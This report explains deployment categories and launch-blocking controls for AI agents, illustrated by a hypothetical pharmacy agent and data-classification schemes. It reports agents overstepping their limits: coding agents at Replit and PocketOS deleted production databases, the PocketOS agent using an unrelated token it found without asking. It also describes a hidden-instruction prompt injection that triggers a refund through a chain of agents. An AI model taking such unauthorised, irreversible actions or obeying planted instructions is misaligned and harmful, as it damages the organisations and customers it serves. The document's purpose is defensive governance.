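# Deployment Categories and Launch-Blocking Controls for AI Agents

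## AI agents, their actions and what blocks a launch

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools that read or change other systems. Organisations that build or use agents often sort them into deployment categories, such as prototype, beta, production and regulated use, and refuse to launch an agent until the safeguards for its category are in place. How strict the safeguards are depends mainly on how sensitive the agent's data is and whether its actions can be undone. Companies, public bodies and researchers have published several such schemes, but no authoritative standard defines all four categories. This report therefore synthesises its four-category scheme, and some of the definitions, from published sources.

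### The parts of an agent

People who study agents do not agree on what counts as one. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), briefly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a fuller account that lists an agent's parts.

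The model interprets a request and works out the steps. Instructions in ordinary language set out its role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier work or outside sources. Tools connect the model to other systems so it can search a database, write a file or make a payment. A single use of a tool is a tool call. Permissions determine what the agent can do with each tool, for instance whether it can only read customer records or also change them. IMDA also counts controls and logs as parts of an agent, which is sensible because two agents with the same model can differ greatly in what they can damage.

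IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to do them. A coding agent that can freely search and read any file but change none of them has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. One that can modify files and browse the web, but only with a person's approval at every step, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

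### Why acting differs from answering

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can notice the mistake and discard the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this an informational failure. An agent's failures are operational, and nothing the model writes afterwards will undo a deleted record, a submitted form or a triggered payment. Errors also compound, because an agent that guesses at its second step treats the guess as settled in later steps and typically leaves no record of having guessed.

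In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him, and he tried for two hours to get it to return to plain web searches. The exchange was unpleasant, but he could end it by closing the window. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live data behind a working service, and the founder found out only after the deletion was complete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases in a study of 695 documented incidents. It concludes that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement, and that the organisation sets that amount when it deploys the agent. The incidents come from public repositories, so the study cannot measure how often agents fail. The finding about deployment still matters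 for a launch decision, which has to assess the agent with its tools and permissions rather than rely on a safety score for the model alone.

Even an ordinary technical fault has different consequences once a system can act. If the connection drops while a chatbot is answering, the user can ask again, but if it drops while an agent is making a payment, retrying may pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called UndoBench, in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, a change to the software around the model cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The change added a unique key to every write so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat.

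A formal version of the distinction appears in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of agents' actions. It divides the state of the agent's environment at time $t$ into an internal and an external part, $s_t = (s_t^{int}, s_t^{ext})$. The external part covers such things as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and legal commitments. An action bears side effects if it meets two conditions:

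- Taking it leads to a different probability distribution over the next external state than doing nothing would.
- The agent cannot, by itself, freely and instantly reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost.

Reasoning and producing text do not count as actions. For launch decisions, though, this definition is incomplete because it overlooks the information an agent can access. An agent that only reads a medical record changes nothing external, but it now holds information it could disclose, and OpenAI points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a disclosure cannot always be undone. Data sensitivity must therefore be considered separately, alongside reversibility.

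Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. But 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions. The data dates from late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. An agent that emails customers all day would presumably have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

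### What an agent can do and what it may do

A credential, such as a password or an access token, determines whether a system will accept an agent's requests, but not whether the organisation wanted a particular request. OpenAI illustrates this gap with the example of an invoice. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything unusual and decides whether to go ahead or ask. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and adapts when information is missing.

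Suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier may be approved and the price may be within the payment limit, so every technical check passes. But renewing means signing a contract, which is a new commitment with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that job. The employee would have recognised this and referred the renewal to someone else, and the conventional software would have stopped because it had no rule for renewals. Only the agent is likely to go ahead, because renewing seems to help with its task. OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to its task and put an approval step outside the agent's control, so that the agent can process routine invoices but a person must approve new commitments.

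*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) sets a similar limit. An agent in the finance department can prepare a $75,000 payment but must wait for the required approval before sending the instruction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian speak of an "authority gap" when the next step would create a real commitment or a high-impact change and the user has not clearly approved that exact step. They want written policy, tied to particular tools, to decide what counts as high impact, because the model's own reading of the request is too weak a basis.

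In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, used a valid credential to act without authorisation. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, an area for testing code, when it hit a credential mismatch. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that it searched unrelated files and found a token meant for simple jobs such as managing web domains. The token carried full authority over the company's cloud infrastructure. The cloud system accepted it, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups. It did so without asking for confirmation, the founder Jer Crane said in Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The head of the hosting company later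 helped to restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). These reports rely heavily on Crane, who blamed the surrounding infrastructure.

### Categories, tiers and controls

A deployment category is the stage or setting in which an organisation lets an agent run. Prototype, beta and production are stages also used for ordinary software, and roughly mean an early trial, a limited release and full live use. Regulated use is more of a setting, where the law or a regulator attaches conditions to the work. Each category has its own list of required controls. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, takes a similar approach, in which every agent has a documented owner, a lifecycle state and criteria for moving from one state to another.

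A risk tier is a rating of how much harm an agent could do. It is separate from the deployment category, though the two are easy to confuse because organisations tend to give their more mature agents more power. A prototype that can write to the payroll system belongs in a high tier, while a production agent that summarises press releases for the whole company belongs in a low one. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but this did not limit the harm because the agent reached the production database from there.

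*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) has the team confirm an agent's risk tier when it specifies the agent, and treats deployment as a separate phase with its own tests. Higher-risk agents require more evidence and oversight. Tiers can also apply to kinds of task within one agent. For example, IMDA describes the automation company Dayos, whose live IT-support agent handles password resets by itself but does not touch production deployments.

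A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs harm. According to IMDA, the kinds most relevant to agents are access controls, which limit what an agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour; and requirements for human approval. The wider definition used here also includes backups, logs and a named owner.

A control is launch-blocking if its absence or failure stops the launch, whatever the agent's other results. It is advisory if the organisation records and weighs its absence but can still go ahead. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, calls much the same idea a hard block. The paper proposes an index that scores an agent on its behaviour, operating context, compliance with rules and governance by the organisation. A hard block prevents approval however high the combined score is.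 Bousetouane argues that without hard blocks, high scores elsewhere could offset a serious defect, such as a breach in the use of tools.

OpenAI uses "advisory" a little differently, for checks on an agent's live actions, such as a model that reviews a proposed payment and recommends a second look. A policy that blocks any payment above a threshold is instead an enforced control. OpenAI holds that a company needs more than advisory checks to prevent an effect it cannot allow to happen automatically. If that is right, the enforced control is a strong candidate for the launch-blocking list, because the agent would otherwise have only advisory checks.

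### The launch gate

A launch gate is the decision point at which someone checks the evidence before an agent enters a deployment category. *Launch readiness*, a practitioner's guide, requires every agent to have passing test results, resistance to simulated attack, an accountable owner, operational controls and a commitment to maintenance before it becomes active. A technically excellent agent still fails if nobody has agreed to own it or it has no kill switch.

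Test results are poor evidence of an agent's restraint. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian show that common benchmarks reward finishing the task, so an agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right scores as well as one that checked. They also cite the observation that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Under Bousetouane's rule, missing evidence does not count as satisfied evidence, so a launch review treats a company that cannot show that its rollback procedure works the same as a company without one.

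However, making every control launch-blocking would probably lead staff to bypass the launch gate. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

### An invented example: the pharmacy agent

A hypothetical online pharmacy has a customer-support agent that reads orders, drafts messages, issues refunds of up to $200 and cancels orders. The orders contain prescriptions, so reading them exposes the agent to health information. A draft harms nobody until someone sends it. A refund moves money. A cancellation could leave a patient without medicine, and reinstating the order two days later may not undo the harm.

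The $200 limit restricts only the amount. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a state revenue department uses three agents to handle citizens' grievances and one of them can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A grievance arrives with a scanned attachment containing an instruction, invisible to people but readable by the model, to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully, the department agent drafts a closure from the summary, and the request reaches the agent with the refund tool. No component has a bug, and the sum is within the limit. A scanned prescription could contain a similar hidden instruction asking the pharmacy's agent for $200. The possible damage depends on the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision, which OpenAI calls its maximum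 completed effect.

*Never the Number* (2026) proposes a principle that would rule out the whole problem. A component able to make things up may influence which action a system proposes, but never which action it executes. The paper explicitly presents this as a hypothesis, since the work behind it did not include building such a system for actions. At the pharmacy, the principle would require a separate confirmation for every refund or cancellation, which seems excessive for a $5 refund but reasonable for cancelling somebody's insulin.

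Suppose a pharmacy wants to launch an AI agent on Monday. The agent has done well in tests, but it keeps no log of the prescriptions it opens, and nobody has tried its off switch. The pharmacy has to decide whether either gap is reason enough to wait. Every organisation that launches agents has to decide more generally which missing controls should stop a launch, for which agents, and on what evidence.

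## The four deployment categories and the controls each requires

To decide whether the missing log and untested off switch should stop the pharmacy's Monday launch, we first need to know what kind of launch it is. Letting two pharmacists try the agent on invented orders is very different from letting it answer every customer who writes in. The table below lists the controls each deployment category requires.

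The table is a synthesis, and a sensible organisation could fill in several cells differently. It assumes an agent whose access widens as it advances, from invented data to real records and from practice runs to live changes. "Absent" means the category does not require the control, even as an advisory one.

*Controls by deployment category (a synthesis)*

| Control | Prototype | Beta | Production | Regulated use |
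|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Blocking | Blocking | Blocking | Blocking |
| Separate identity (the agent's own account, not an employee's) | Absent | Advisory | Blocking | Blocking |
| Least privilege (only the permissions the task needs) | Advisory | Blocking | Blocking | Blocking |
| Isolation (a boundary around what the agent can reach) | Blocking | Blocking | Advisory | Blocking |
| Logging | Advisory | Blocking | Blocking | Blocking |
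| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) | Absent | Advisory | Blocking | Blocking |
| Human approval | Absent | Blocking, for every change | Blocking, for high-impact changes | Blocking, for high-impact changes |
| Tested rollback (a way back to an earlier state that someone has tried) | Absent | Advisory | Blocking | Blocking |
| Incident response (a plan for failures, including an off switch) | Absent | Advisory | Blocking | Blocking |
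| Audit evidence (records that an outsider can rely on) | Absent | Absent | Advisory | Blocking |

### Prototype

A prototype is an early version that developers run to test whether an idea works. Only the team building it has access. It uses invented or public data, and its tools act on copies, such as a test database or a mailbox that nobody reads.

A prototype exposes the organisation to very little risk as long as the agent is confined to its sandbox (a closed-off test environment), so isolation is a launch-blocking control from the start. Most of the gaps in the prototype column are acceptable only because of that isolation. The team can delete the sandbox and start again, so it needs no rollback procedure, and payments from fictitious accounts need no approval. Neither reason applies if the agent can reach live systems, as the PocketOS agent could from its staging environment. Reviewers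 of a prototype should therefore search for live credentials the agent can reach, whatever the environment is called.

A named owner is also blocking, because naming one takes a minute and somebody has to delete the prototype when the experiment ends. Least privilege and logging are only advisory, since excess permissions on a test database endanger nothing and a missing log mostly just slows the developers down, though it can slow them down a lot. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends recording an agent's whole trajectory, meaning its reasoning steps, tool calls and tool outputs. Many failures are visible only there, and a wrong decision at step 7 may not cause a visible problem until step 50.

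### Beta

In a beta, a limited group of real users tries the agent, knowing it is a trial. The agent has access to those users' real data and proposes real changes, but a person approves each change before it happens. The new risk is that mistakes affect real people and records, although not many of them.

Least privilege becomes launch-blocking because an agent with unnecessary permissions on a live system can do damage. Logging becomes launch-blocking because the point of a beta is to learn from what happens, and because the organisation may have to find out whose data the agent has seen. Huo and colleagues advise keeping trajectories at least until the rollout ends, indexed by task, date and outcome. The pharmacy's agent would fail the logging requirement because it has no such log.

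Human approval becomes a launch-blocking control because nobody yet has evidence of how the agent behaves on real cases. It is also a common default in commercial products, even some that have left beta. In OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies build inside ChatGPT, actions that can write to other systems require human approval by default. Builders can also limit the values that an agent passes to a tool. Anthropic has a similar default for connected apps in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. For each task, users must approve every tool that can make changes. A tool is exempt only if its connector, the link to the outside app, labels it as read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so users must approve all of them. This irritates users but is sensible for a beta, where it is safer to assume that an unknown tool can do harm.

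Isolation is still a launch-blocking control, but the boundary now surrounds the trial group's records instead of a sandbox. A separate identity for the agent is advisory. Sure warns against treating a user's access and an agent's access as interchangeable, and when an agent uses an employee's account, it is hard to tell afterwards which of them did what. With a dozen testers, however, the team can ask them what they did.

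Rollback and incident response are advisory for a similar reason. The agent makes few changes, a person has seen each one, and the developers are watching. Testers can stop most damage by refusing to approve anything further, although this does not stop the agent from reading.

Adversarial testing has the most doubtful advisory rating in the beta column. Well-meaning testers may still give the agent malicious documents, and an instruction hidden in a scanned prescription works just as well in a trial. If a beta agent reads anything written by outsiders, the organisation should probably make adversarial testing blocking too.

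An organisation should also check that its existing safeguards apply to the trial. Under OpenAI's early-access terms for business use of Atlas, its web browser with an agent mode, controls from elsewhere in a customer's workspace do not automatically apply. OpenAI's external security attestations also did not cover Atlas, and the company recommended caution with "regulated, confidential, or production data".

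### Production

In production, the agent serves all the employees or customers it was built for, at any hour, usually without its developers watching. It can read whatever data the task requires and makes routine changes without asking for approval.

The new exposure comes from running the agent at scale and from its dealings with strangers. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 500. A beta of 100 tasks has about an 82% chance of showing no such mistake, but at 10,000 tasks a day the agent would make about 20 of them daily. Small trials often miss rare failures, so the organisation has to be ready to repair failures it did not find during the beta.

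Tested rollback, incident response and a separate identity for the agent therefore become blocking. The agent needs its own identity because asking around no longer works with thousands of users, and the organisation must be able to cut off the agent without locking out an employee. The pharmacy's untested off switch would be acceptable in a beta, but it blocks a production launch.

Adversarial testing becomes blocking because anyone can now send the agent a message. This would delay many teams. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered requirements such as security, performance and resilience. They also recommend a full rehearsal in an environment that mirrors production, checking the files and records the agent changed as well as its answers.

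Human approval remains a launch-blocking control but covers fewer decisions. Huo and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which decisions need review before the agent acts, which need review afterwards and which need none. By this stage, the beta's logs should help sort decisions into these three groups.

Isolation is the only control that loosens in production, because a production agent has to reach live systems to be useful. Limits on each tool provide most of the protection instead. Isolation should still be a launch-blocking control for an agent that runs code it has written. For instance, when Anthropic's Cowork runs on a user's own computer, its code stays in a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one.

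Suppliers use "general availability" to mean that a product is offered for ordinary use, and the controls they add at that point resemble those in the production column. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, from April 2026, announced several such controls along with Cowork's general availability. Administrators could turn the agent on for particular teams, let it read from a connected app but not write to it, and receive a record of each tool call, including whether a person or an automatic rule had approved it. Even now that Cowork is generally available, Anthropic advises users not to give it access to files with sensitive information, because the risk of hidden instructions is "non-zero".

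### Regulated use

In regulated use, such as work with health records, only the people and suppliers that the rules permit may handle the data, and the agent may take only actions that the organisation can later account for. The new risk is scrutiny by outsiders, such as an auditor or a patient's lawyer, who did not see the agent act and have no reason to trust the organisation's description of what it did.

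This is why audit evidence becomes a launch-blocking requirement. An ordinary log helps a team fix its own agent. According to Sure, audit evidence must also resist tampering and link identities, sources, approvals and tool calls well enough for someone to reconstruct a decision. Such evidence is desirable for an unregulated production agent, but its absence harms nobody directly.

Cowork provided event logs before it provided audit evidence. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a security assessment, reports that the agent's activity appeared in neither Anthropic's audit logs nor its Compliance API, which customers use to retrieve records for audits. Conversation histories were stored on users' computers. The university called this the most critical concern and quoted Anthropic's advice that organisations needing audit trails "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". Customers could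 already stream Cowork's events to their monitoring tools, but Anthropic's documentation states that this does not replace audit logging. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced that the records would include Cowork sessions, initially in beta for enterprise customers, and said this "closes a gap". Cowork was already generally available by then, so the company had treated audit evidence much as the table does, as optional for production and necessary for regulated use.

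Isolation again becomes a launch-blocking control because regulated data must not reach a service that isn't allowed to receive it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) describes workspaces where features that do not support compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are off by default. Web search in these workspaces uses only OpenAI's internal index, presumably to keep patient details in queries from reaching outside websites.

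### Published ladders

CAGE-1, Sure's framework for evaluating companies' agents, has the most explicit published ladder. Its levels depend on what the agent can do and how well the organisation can control it:

- **Level 0, experimental:** the agent runs only in a sandbox, with no production access, no sensitive data and no tools that change anything.
- **Level 1, assisted:** it retrieves and summarises approved information but takes no action, and people remain fully responsible for execution.
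- **Level 2, supervised:** it prepares actions, and a person must approve them before execution.
- **Level 3, controlled:** it carries out limited actions by itself, within defined authority, policy and monitoring.
- **Level 4, assured:** it carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring and automatic policy enforcement. It fails safely, leaves evidence that reviewers can replay, and undergoes periodic review.

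Sure advises most companies to start at Levels 1 and 2, and wants a formal evaluation before any high-risk agent runs at Level 3 or 4.

Level 0 is essentially the prototype category, and Level 2 resembles a beta. The other levels match the deployment categories less well, because Sure's levels mainly measure authority. An agent that answers questions about parental leave for 20,000 employees is at Level 1 and in full production, and may never have a reason to move to a higher level. Level 4 also differs from regulated use. An agent that only summarises patients' notes is at Level 1, but health privacy law may apply to it from its first day.

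CAGE-1 also has a separate scale, also numbered 0 to 4, for the quality of the controls. Its levels are uncontrolled, manual, defined, enforced and assured, and evaluators apply it to twelve dimensions such as tool safety, memory and human oversight. The high-risk dimensions should reach at least 3, "enforced", before production. This scale is useful alongside the table, which marks controls as "blocking" without defining what counts as having them. For example, the pharmacy would score 2 for a written policy against refunds over $200 and 3 if the refund tool rejects anything larger. For technical controls in production, a 2 should probably count as missing.

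There is little evidence that the scale predicts anything. Sure applies it to the $75,000 payment case, where the scores for tool safety and auditability rise from 1 without the framework's controls to 4 with them. But Sure made up the case as an illustration, so the improvement is built into the example. Sure also accepts that the framework cannot repair wrong identity data or ambiguous policies, although it may expose them.

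*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a shorter scale of four levels, modelled partly on the development of self-driving cars. An assisted agent makes recommendations and people decide. A collaborative agent shares planning and execution with people. Under supervised autonomy, the agent carries out constrained tasks by itself, subject to review and escalation. Under governed autonomy, it has more freedom within limits that policy sets and auditors can check. Cheng and colleagues would base each move up the scale on demonstrated reliability, but they do not say how much is enough. Their example, a customer-service email agent, is also only an illustration.

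Neither ladder has a level for regulated use. Cheng and colleagues mention finance, healthcare and law as fields where gradual progress is particularly important. They thus treat regulation as part of the agent's surroundings, which seems right.

### What is known about agents in use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on how teams control their agents. It surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 111 respondents who stated their system's stage, 82% said it was in production or a pilot, and a pilot roughly corresponds to the beta category.

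This does not mean that 82% of agents get past the prototype stage, because nearly two thirds of respondents gave no stage. Pan and colleagues also recruited through an agent summit, an online course, social media and a meetup called Agents-in-Production, whose members presumably have agents in production more often than most. Respondents classified their own systems from a list of descriptions, in which "active production" meant full deployment to the intended users in a live environment and a pilot meant deployment to a controlled group. Those who worked on several systems had to choose either the most familiar or the most developed, and the second option favours systems that have already launched. The counts also differ slightly, without explanation. 82% of 111 is 91 systems, but the main analysis keeps only 86 (77%) as deployed.

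The interviewed teams mostly kept their agents safe by limiting what the agents could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. An agent investigating a fault, for example, writes a report and leaves the repair to an engineer. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. In one of these, a code-migration agent tests its changes in a mirrored copy, and the changes go live only after software has verified them. One team put a layer of restricted tools between the agent and the production systems. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them where tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

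In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. Just over half served the organisation's own employees, and several interviewed teams had launched internally first because mistakes there did less harm and experts were close by. Many of these agents would be at Sure's Level 1 or 2, yet their teams consider them in production, so an agent evidently does not need much autonomy to get there.

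The interviewed teams prioritized output quality over security and relied on restrictive design to keep their systems secure. Yet of the 29 deployed systems for which respondents gave an answer, 20 retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Only 3% of respondents ranked transparency and governance as their biggest challenge. Some of the others may have already solved it, but Pan and colleagues think the low ranking reflects respondents' priorities.

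The study cannot show whether any of these controls work. It did not measure how often the agents caused harm, and nobody inspected the systems directly. All 20 interviewed teams had reached a pilot or production, so there were no failed projects to compare them with. The main analysis combines pilots with production, so it cannot show which controls teams add when they move from pilot to production. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the data is now more than a year old. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

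### Why regulated use is not a stage

When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the deployed agents in their survey, the kinds of data that the agents handled barely changed. They suggest that teams connect an agent to its data sources while building the prototype, then keep those connections. The evidence is thin, because the larger group had only 43 answers and most of those came from deployed systems. But if the explanation is right, agents often get access to sensitive data at the prototype stage, when any single ladder would require the fewest controls.

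The main flaw in putting the four categories in one line is that prototype, beta and production measure maturity (how much testing and use an agent has had), while regulated use describes the setting. If the pharmacy's developers load real prescriptions into a prototype, a leak harms patients just as much as it would after launch, and is more likely because nobody has tested the agent properly. Yet on the ladder, this prototype would need only an owner and a boundary.

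An agent's deployment setting has little to do with its maturity, as Anthropic's terms for health data show. Under HIPAA, a healthcare organisation needs a business associate agreement with a supplier that handles patients' information for it. Anthropic's agreement covers its coding agent, Claude Code, in a terminal window on an employee's computer, once the customer has applied the required configuration. The data takes a different route when the customer uses the same agent in an extension for the code editor VS Code on the same computer, or reaches it through another company's cloud, and the agreement does not cover either case.

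Maturity still matters, since Anthropic's agreement excludes features in beta. This suggests that the single ladder can work if an organisation bans regulated data from prototypes and betas, because regulated use then comes last. The ban is a good idea wherever invented data is enough. It is harder to keep when developers need real data to test the hard cases, such as doctors' handwriting on scanned prescriptions, and a developer who breaks it handles regulated data in the category with the weakest controls.

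An agent permitted to handle regulated data may still be loosely controlled. Anthropic removes Cowork's "Skip all approvals" mode when the health configuration is on, but Claude Code's comparable mode, which bypasses permission requests, remains available unless the customer turns it off. The agreement covers this mode, but Anthropic explains that coverage means only that the contract applies, and lets the customer decide whether to allow the mode. A hospital could therefore satisfy its contract while using an agent that acts without asking for approval.

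A two-way scheme fixes the problem with the ladder by classifying every agent by both stage and risk tier. The stage (prototype, beta or production) reflects how much the organisation knows about the agent's behaviour, and the risk tier reflects how much harm the agent could do. Regulated use then becomes a condition that can apply at any stage, rather than a stage of its own. It raises the agent's risk tier and adds the controls that regulations require.

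The first three columns of the table can serve as the list of controls for a middle tier. A low-tier production agent, such as one that summarises press releases, can go without human approval and rollback because it changes nothing. A prototype that reads real prescriptions goes into a high tier and immediately needs most of the controls in the regulated-use column, including least privilege, logging and audit evidence. If its tools write only to copies, it can do without approval and rollback until it gets access to live orders. Sure's framework is already close to this approach, since it requires much less evidence for an agent that summarises public FAQs than for one that can issue refunds.

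Using separate stages and tiers is more complex. Three of each make nine combinations, so ten controls require 90 decisions instead of the table's 40. The split also gives developers a reason to argue that their agent belongs in a lower tier. A small company with two agents may do better to keep the four categories and apply the regulated-use column whenever regulated data is involved.

Under either approach, the pharmacy cannot launch its agent to customers on Monday. The agent would be handling patients' prescriptions in production, so the missing log and the untested off switch both block the launch. The pharmacy could still start a prototype that day, using invented orders and giving the agent no access to live credentials.

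## How the sensitivity of data changes the controls

The pharmacy's developers can start with invented orders because leaking an invented order harms nobody. Once the agent reads real prescriptions, its controls have to reflect how much harm disclosing, altering or losing them would cause. Organisations rated data this way long before they had agents. Their methods are a good start, but they mostly assume that software sends data only where a programmer told it to.

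### From a label to a list of controls

Classifying data means giving it a lasting label that determines how people and software should handle it. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such labels as vital for protecting data at scale. A common scheme has four classes. The examples and controls below are a synthesis.

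| Class | Example at the pharmacy | Controls for an agent that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Opening hours | Protection against unauthorised changes |
| Internal | Staff rota | Employee login, ordinary logging |
| Confidential | Supplier contracts | Access for named staff only, approved tools, a log of each access |
| Restricted | Prescriptions | All of the above, one record at a time, and checks on everything that leaves |

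The names and number of classes are conventions. Stanford's *Risk Classifications* has three classes (Low, Moderate and High Risk) and puts health information and credit card numbers in High Risk. Before 2015, Stanford had four classes with different names.

Classifying data doesn't protect it, so Stanford also publishes a table of the services that staff can use for each class. Although passport numbers and patients' health information are both High Risk, staff can discuss only the former in a private Slack channel. They can email health information only with "Secure:" in the subject line. They can't use any service in the table for payment card data. A company could write a similar table for an agent's tools, listing the classes of data that each tool can receive.

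Stanford gives mixed data the highest class it contains, so an order that combines a public price with a prescription is restricted. An organization first has to find its sensitive data, which is hard when the data is in emails and scans instead of database columns. NIST's *Data Classification Practices* (2026) demonstrates commercial tools that find and label such data. It uses a synthetic dataset, so a pharmacy should still test the tools on its own scans.

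### The US federal method

US federal agencies must follow NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. Other organisations can choose to. The method considers three ways in which things could go wrong for each type of information:

- **Confidentiality:** someone sees the information without permission.
- **Integrity:** someone changes or destroys it without permission.
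- **Availability:** people who need it cannot get it.

The agency rates the potential impact of each as low, moderate or high. Low means a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to individuals. Moderate means a serious effect, which can include significant harm to people but not death or life-threatening injury. High means a severe or catastrophic effect, which can include loss of life.

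A system usually holds several types of information, and its rating for each objective $o$ is the highest among them, $r_o = \max_t r_{t,o}$, where $r_{t,o}$ is the rating of information type $t$ for that objective. NIST gives the example of a power plant whose control system holds sensor readings and routine office records. The readings are not secret, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so they rate high for integrity and availability. The office records rate low for all three objectives. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could also learn how the control system works.

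FIPS 199 does not combine these three ratings. A second standard, FIPS 200 (NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, 2006), reduces them to a single level by again taking the highest, $L = \max(r_C, r_I, r_A)$. The level determines which of three lists of controls applies. These lists now appear in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*.

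NIST uses the highest rating even when a system's other two ratings are low, on the grounds that a failure in one objective usually affects the others. For example, a thief who reads a password file can then change records. Organisations can remove controls that don't fit their system, but they must account for every control on the list and record why they removed any.

### Rating the pharmacy's agent

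The hypothetical pharmacy might rate its information as follows.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Orders | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Refund records | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Public price list | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Moderate** |

A changed dose or a wrongly cancelled insulin order could kill someone, so prescriptions and orders rate high for integrity. They rate moderate for availability, assuming staff can telephone doctors and patients during an outage. The confidentiality rating is the most debatable. Most leaks of a prescription would cause distress or embarrassment, but a patient with a violent partner could be in danger if the partner learned of a prescription for contraceptives. A reviewer could reasonably rate confidentiality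 high, but the overall level would not change because the integrity rating already makes it high.

The agent therefore needs the strictest list of controls mainly because of what could happen if somebody altered its data. A team that considered only secrecy would have chosen the moderate list. Stanford's scheme also puts prescriptions in its top class, but does so because the law protects them. The pharmacy will probably also need controls beyond the federal list, since NIST did not design the lists for information that the law specially protects.

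Organisations also need to adjust the definitions to their size. Clayton State, a US university, decided that definitions developed for large federal agencies did not scale well to a university and wrote its own. A small pharmacy should likewise decide in advance what counts as a "major financial loss", perhaps $50,000.

A more serious weakness is that the method rates an agent by the information it handles and not by what it can do. NIST recognised in 2004 that a system's running programs need protection as well as its information, but left them out of the rating for simplicity. It assumed that the information's ratings would already reflect the worst case. This assumption fails for an agent that reads only public news but can post from the company's social media account. That information is rated low, yet one false post about a medicine could do serious damage. The method can also overrate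 an agent, because one that can only read prescriptions gets the same high integrity rating as one that can rewrite them.

### What an agent adds

When an agent reads a prescription, the text enters its context window, the text the model uses to decide what to do next. Anything there can end up in a later tool call, even if the developers didn't foresee it. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* lists several ways an agent can leak data: sending content to an outside supplier through a tool, retrieving a whole folder when it needed one file, changing a document's sharing settings, or putting confidential details in an automatic email. Agents often inherit their user's permissions, so they may be able to open everything the user can.

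Data can also remain after the task ends. If the pharmacy's agent saves a note about one patient in its memory, the note could surface in another patient's conversation days later. Logs can retain sensitive data too. NIST requires agencies to protect system information, such as password files, as carefully as the most sensitive user data on the system. By the same reasoning, if the pharmacy adds the access log it lacks and the log copies each prescription, the log itself will be restricted. Recording only the order number, the time and the tool call would be safer and would still show whose data the agent had seen.

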